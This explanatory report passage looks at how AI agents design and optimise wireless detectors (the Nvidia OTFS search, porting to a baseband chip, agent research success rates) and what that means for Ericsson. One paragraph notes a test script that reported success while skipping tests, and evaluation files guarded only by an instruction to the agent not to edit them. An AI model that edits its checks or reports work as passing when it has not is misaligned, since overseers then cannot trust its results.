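The system used OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to produce 1,890 working detectors in 60 rounds. The researchers chose one that scored 0.549 and took 2.17 milliseconds per frame on an Nvidia graphics processor. All four conventional detectors made more errors, and the fastest of them took 7.76 milliseconds, 3.6 times as long. The researchers had tuned the conventional detectors with the same software, which makes the comparison fairer.

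They also report that the new detector is 66 times faster than a standard linear method, but most of that gain probably comes from a known mathematical shortcut. The standard method had to process the whole channel matrix at once. The search also found linear detectors that split the matrix into smaller blocks, and the most accurate detector in the linear family took only 2.24 milliseconds.

The second task was to receive data without any pilots. Neural networks could already do this if the transmitter used an irregular pattern of signal values. A regular QAM grid looks the same after a quarter turn, so a receiver without pilots can't detect whether the channel has rotated it. The irregular pattern lacks this symmetry, and the agents used that to write a conventional algorithm that delivered about as much data as the neural network. The algorithm made about as many errors as a receiver with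 pilots, but all 14 symbols in the slot carried data instead of 12, an increase of 17%.

The result is impressive because there was no existing non-neural method for this exact problem to copy. But the algorithm took 1.23 milliseconds per run, compared with 0.69 for the neural network, and each slot lasts only 0.5 milliseconds. A base station would need a faster version or have to process several slots in parallel. The simulated users also moved at no more than 3 metres a second, about jogging speed.

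Each task took about four days on 16 graphics processors and cost roughly $2,500 in language model fees, which is cheap compared with an engineer's salary. The researchers did not report how long people spent preparing the tasks and evaluation programs, or whether a second search would do as well. They also did not give engineers the same tasks, so the study doesn't show how much time the system saved.

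Neither result fits the basics that 3GPP agreed in June, because the first uses OTFS and the second needs an irregular pattern instead of uniform QAM. The method could still help Ericsson improve receivers for signals that the standard allows.

Aït Aoudia and colleagues found that smaller, less capable language models produced much worse algorithms on difficult tasks and followed instructions less reliably. Searching for new algorithms depends more on a model's general ability than translating code does. Ericsson may therefore have less reason to use Mistral for this research than for translating its old code, unless the research has to stay on Ericsson's own machines.

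### Moving an algorithm onto a baseband chip

Nvidia measured speed on graphics processors, while many radios use much smaller chips. Mittag, Brechtel and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Agentic AI for the 6G Physical Layer*, tried to run the OTFS detector on a commercial NXP baseband chip. The published version needed 62.9 megabytes to store its description of the channel, but the chip had only about 28 kilobytes available. The researchers had to shrink the grid of symbols from 64 × 64 to 8 × 4 to make the detector fit.

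They gave the job to an agent using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. It wrote a reference version in Python and a working version in C, then optimised the code for the chip, partly in assembly language. It did this for Nvidia's detector, four conventional detectors and a new one of its own. A simulator counted the processor cycles each version needed. All 12 programs later took exactly as many cycles on the real chip as in the simulator.

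The first working versions were far too slow. The linear detector took about 50 milliseconds to process a frame that lasts 0.267 milliseconds. After optimisation it took 0.03 milliseconds and made the same number of errors, within the accuracy of the test. This is also encouraging for Ericsson's code translation, because it shows that an agent can work on speed if it can measure speed accurately.

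The agent's own detector needed 34,010 cycles per frame, 13.9% fewer than its version of Nvidia's. The new detector had a slightly lower error score, 0.51 against 0.56, but each figure was uncertain by about 0.15, so the researchers claim only that the two are equally accurate. Three of the six optimised detectors were still too slow to keep up with incoming frames. The simple linear detector was the fastest, which shows how much the best choice depends on problem size and hardware.

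The hardware tests also revealed faults in the checking software. One script counted tests as skipped when software was missing and then reported success, so an engineer who read only the final message would have believed that the detectors had passed. Mittag and colleagues also protected the evaluation programs only by instructing the agent not to edit them, which is a weaker protection than Nvidia's.

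The researchers repeated the work on two detectors to test how much documentation helped. Without manuals or notes, the agent still wrote correct programs, but they ran about half as fast. The evidence is weak because there was only one run of each kind, but it supports giving agents the manuals for Ericsson's own chips.

The study shows that an agent can do this specialised work, but not that it works more cheaply than a human engineer or a conventional optimisation tool, because it included neither for comparison. The researchers also did not measure power consumption or send any signals over the air.

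### How well do agents do research in general?

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) provides one of the few measures of agents doing researchers' everyday work. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents working without human help in October completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%.

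These figures may not carry over to Ericsson. OpenAI warned that its researchers may have changed which tasks they gave to agents, so part of the rise could come from people choosing tasks better. The tasks were also in AI research, where an agent can often get an answer by running more code, while radio research sometimes has to wait for a laboratory, a field trial or a 3GPP meeting. The researchers also used OpenAI's agents, not Mistral's.

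The average also combines very different success rates. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% at writing the code that serves models to users. Writing this serving code is more like baseband programming, because the code has to run fast on particular chips.

The time an agent saves also depends on how long its results take to check, not only on its success rate. Suppose an engineer gives an agent 100 tasks that each take three hours by hand, the agent completes 46, and checking each result takes an hour. The engineer spends 100 hours checking and 162 hours doing the other 54 tasks, for a total of 262 hours, 13% less than the 300 hours needed without the agent. If each check took two hours, the total would be 362 hours, more than doing every task by hand.

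### From simulation to real radio conditions

Nvidia's OTFS tests gave the receiver exact channel values. A real receiver has to estimate them, and any error acts like extra noise. If the signal is 40 times as strong as the noise, and the receiver estimates each part of the channel from a single pilot as strong as the signal, the estimation error roughly doubles the noise. The receiver then performs about as if the signal were only 20 times as strong as the noise. All detectors would perform worse, but one that relies heavily on exact channel values could lose more accuracy than the others, which might change the ranking.

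Simulated channels are also simpler than real ones. The OTFS tests used six signal paths with random strengths and delays. In a city, a receiver also picks up interference from neighbouring cells, and amplifiers and oscillators distort the signal in ways that vary between devices. Nvidia tested its pilotless receiver on two channel models that the agents had not used, a useful check against overfitting, but both were standard models from the same family.

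Ericsson could use its outdoor trials to narrow this gap. If it recorded the raw signals at the trial sites, engineers could run the old and new detectors on the same recordings and count the errors. This comparison would include real reflections, interference and hardware faults, but not the rest of the network's response to the new detector. When a detector makes fewer errors, the scheduler chooses higher data rates, which changes the signals. Ericsson would have to run the new detector live to measure that effect.
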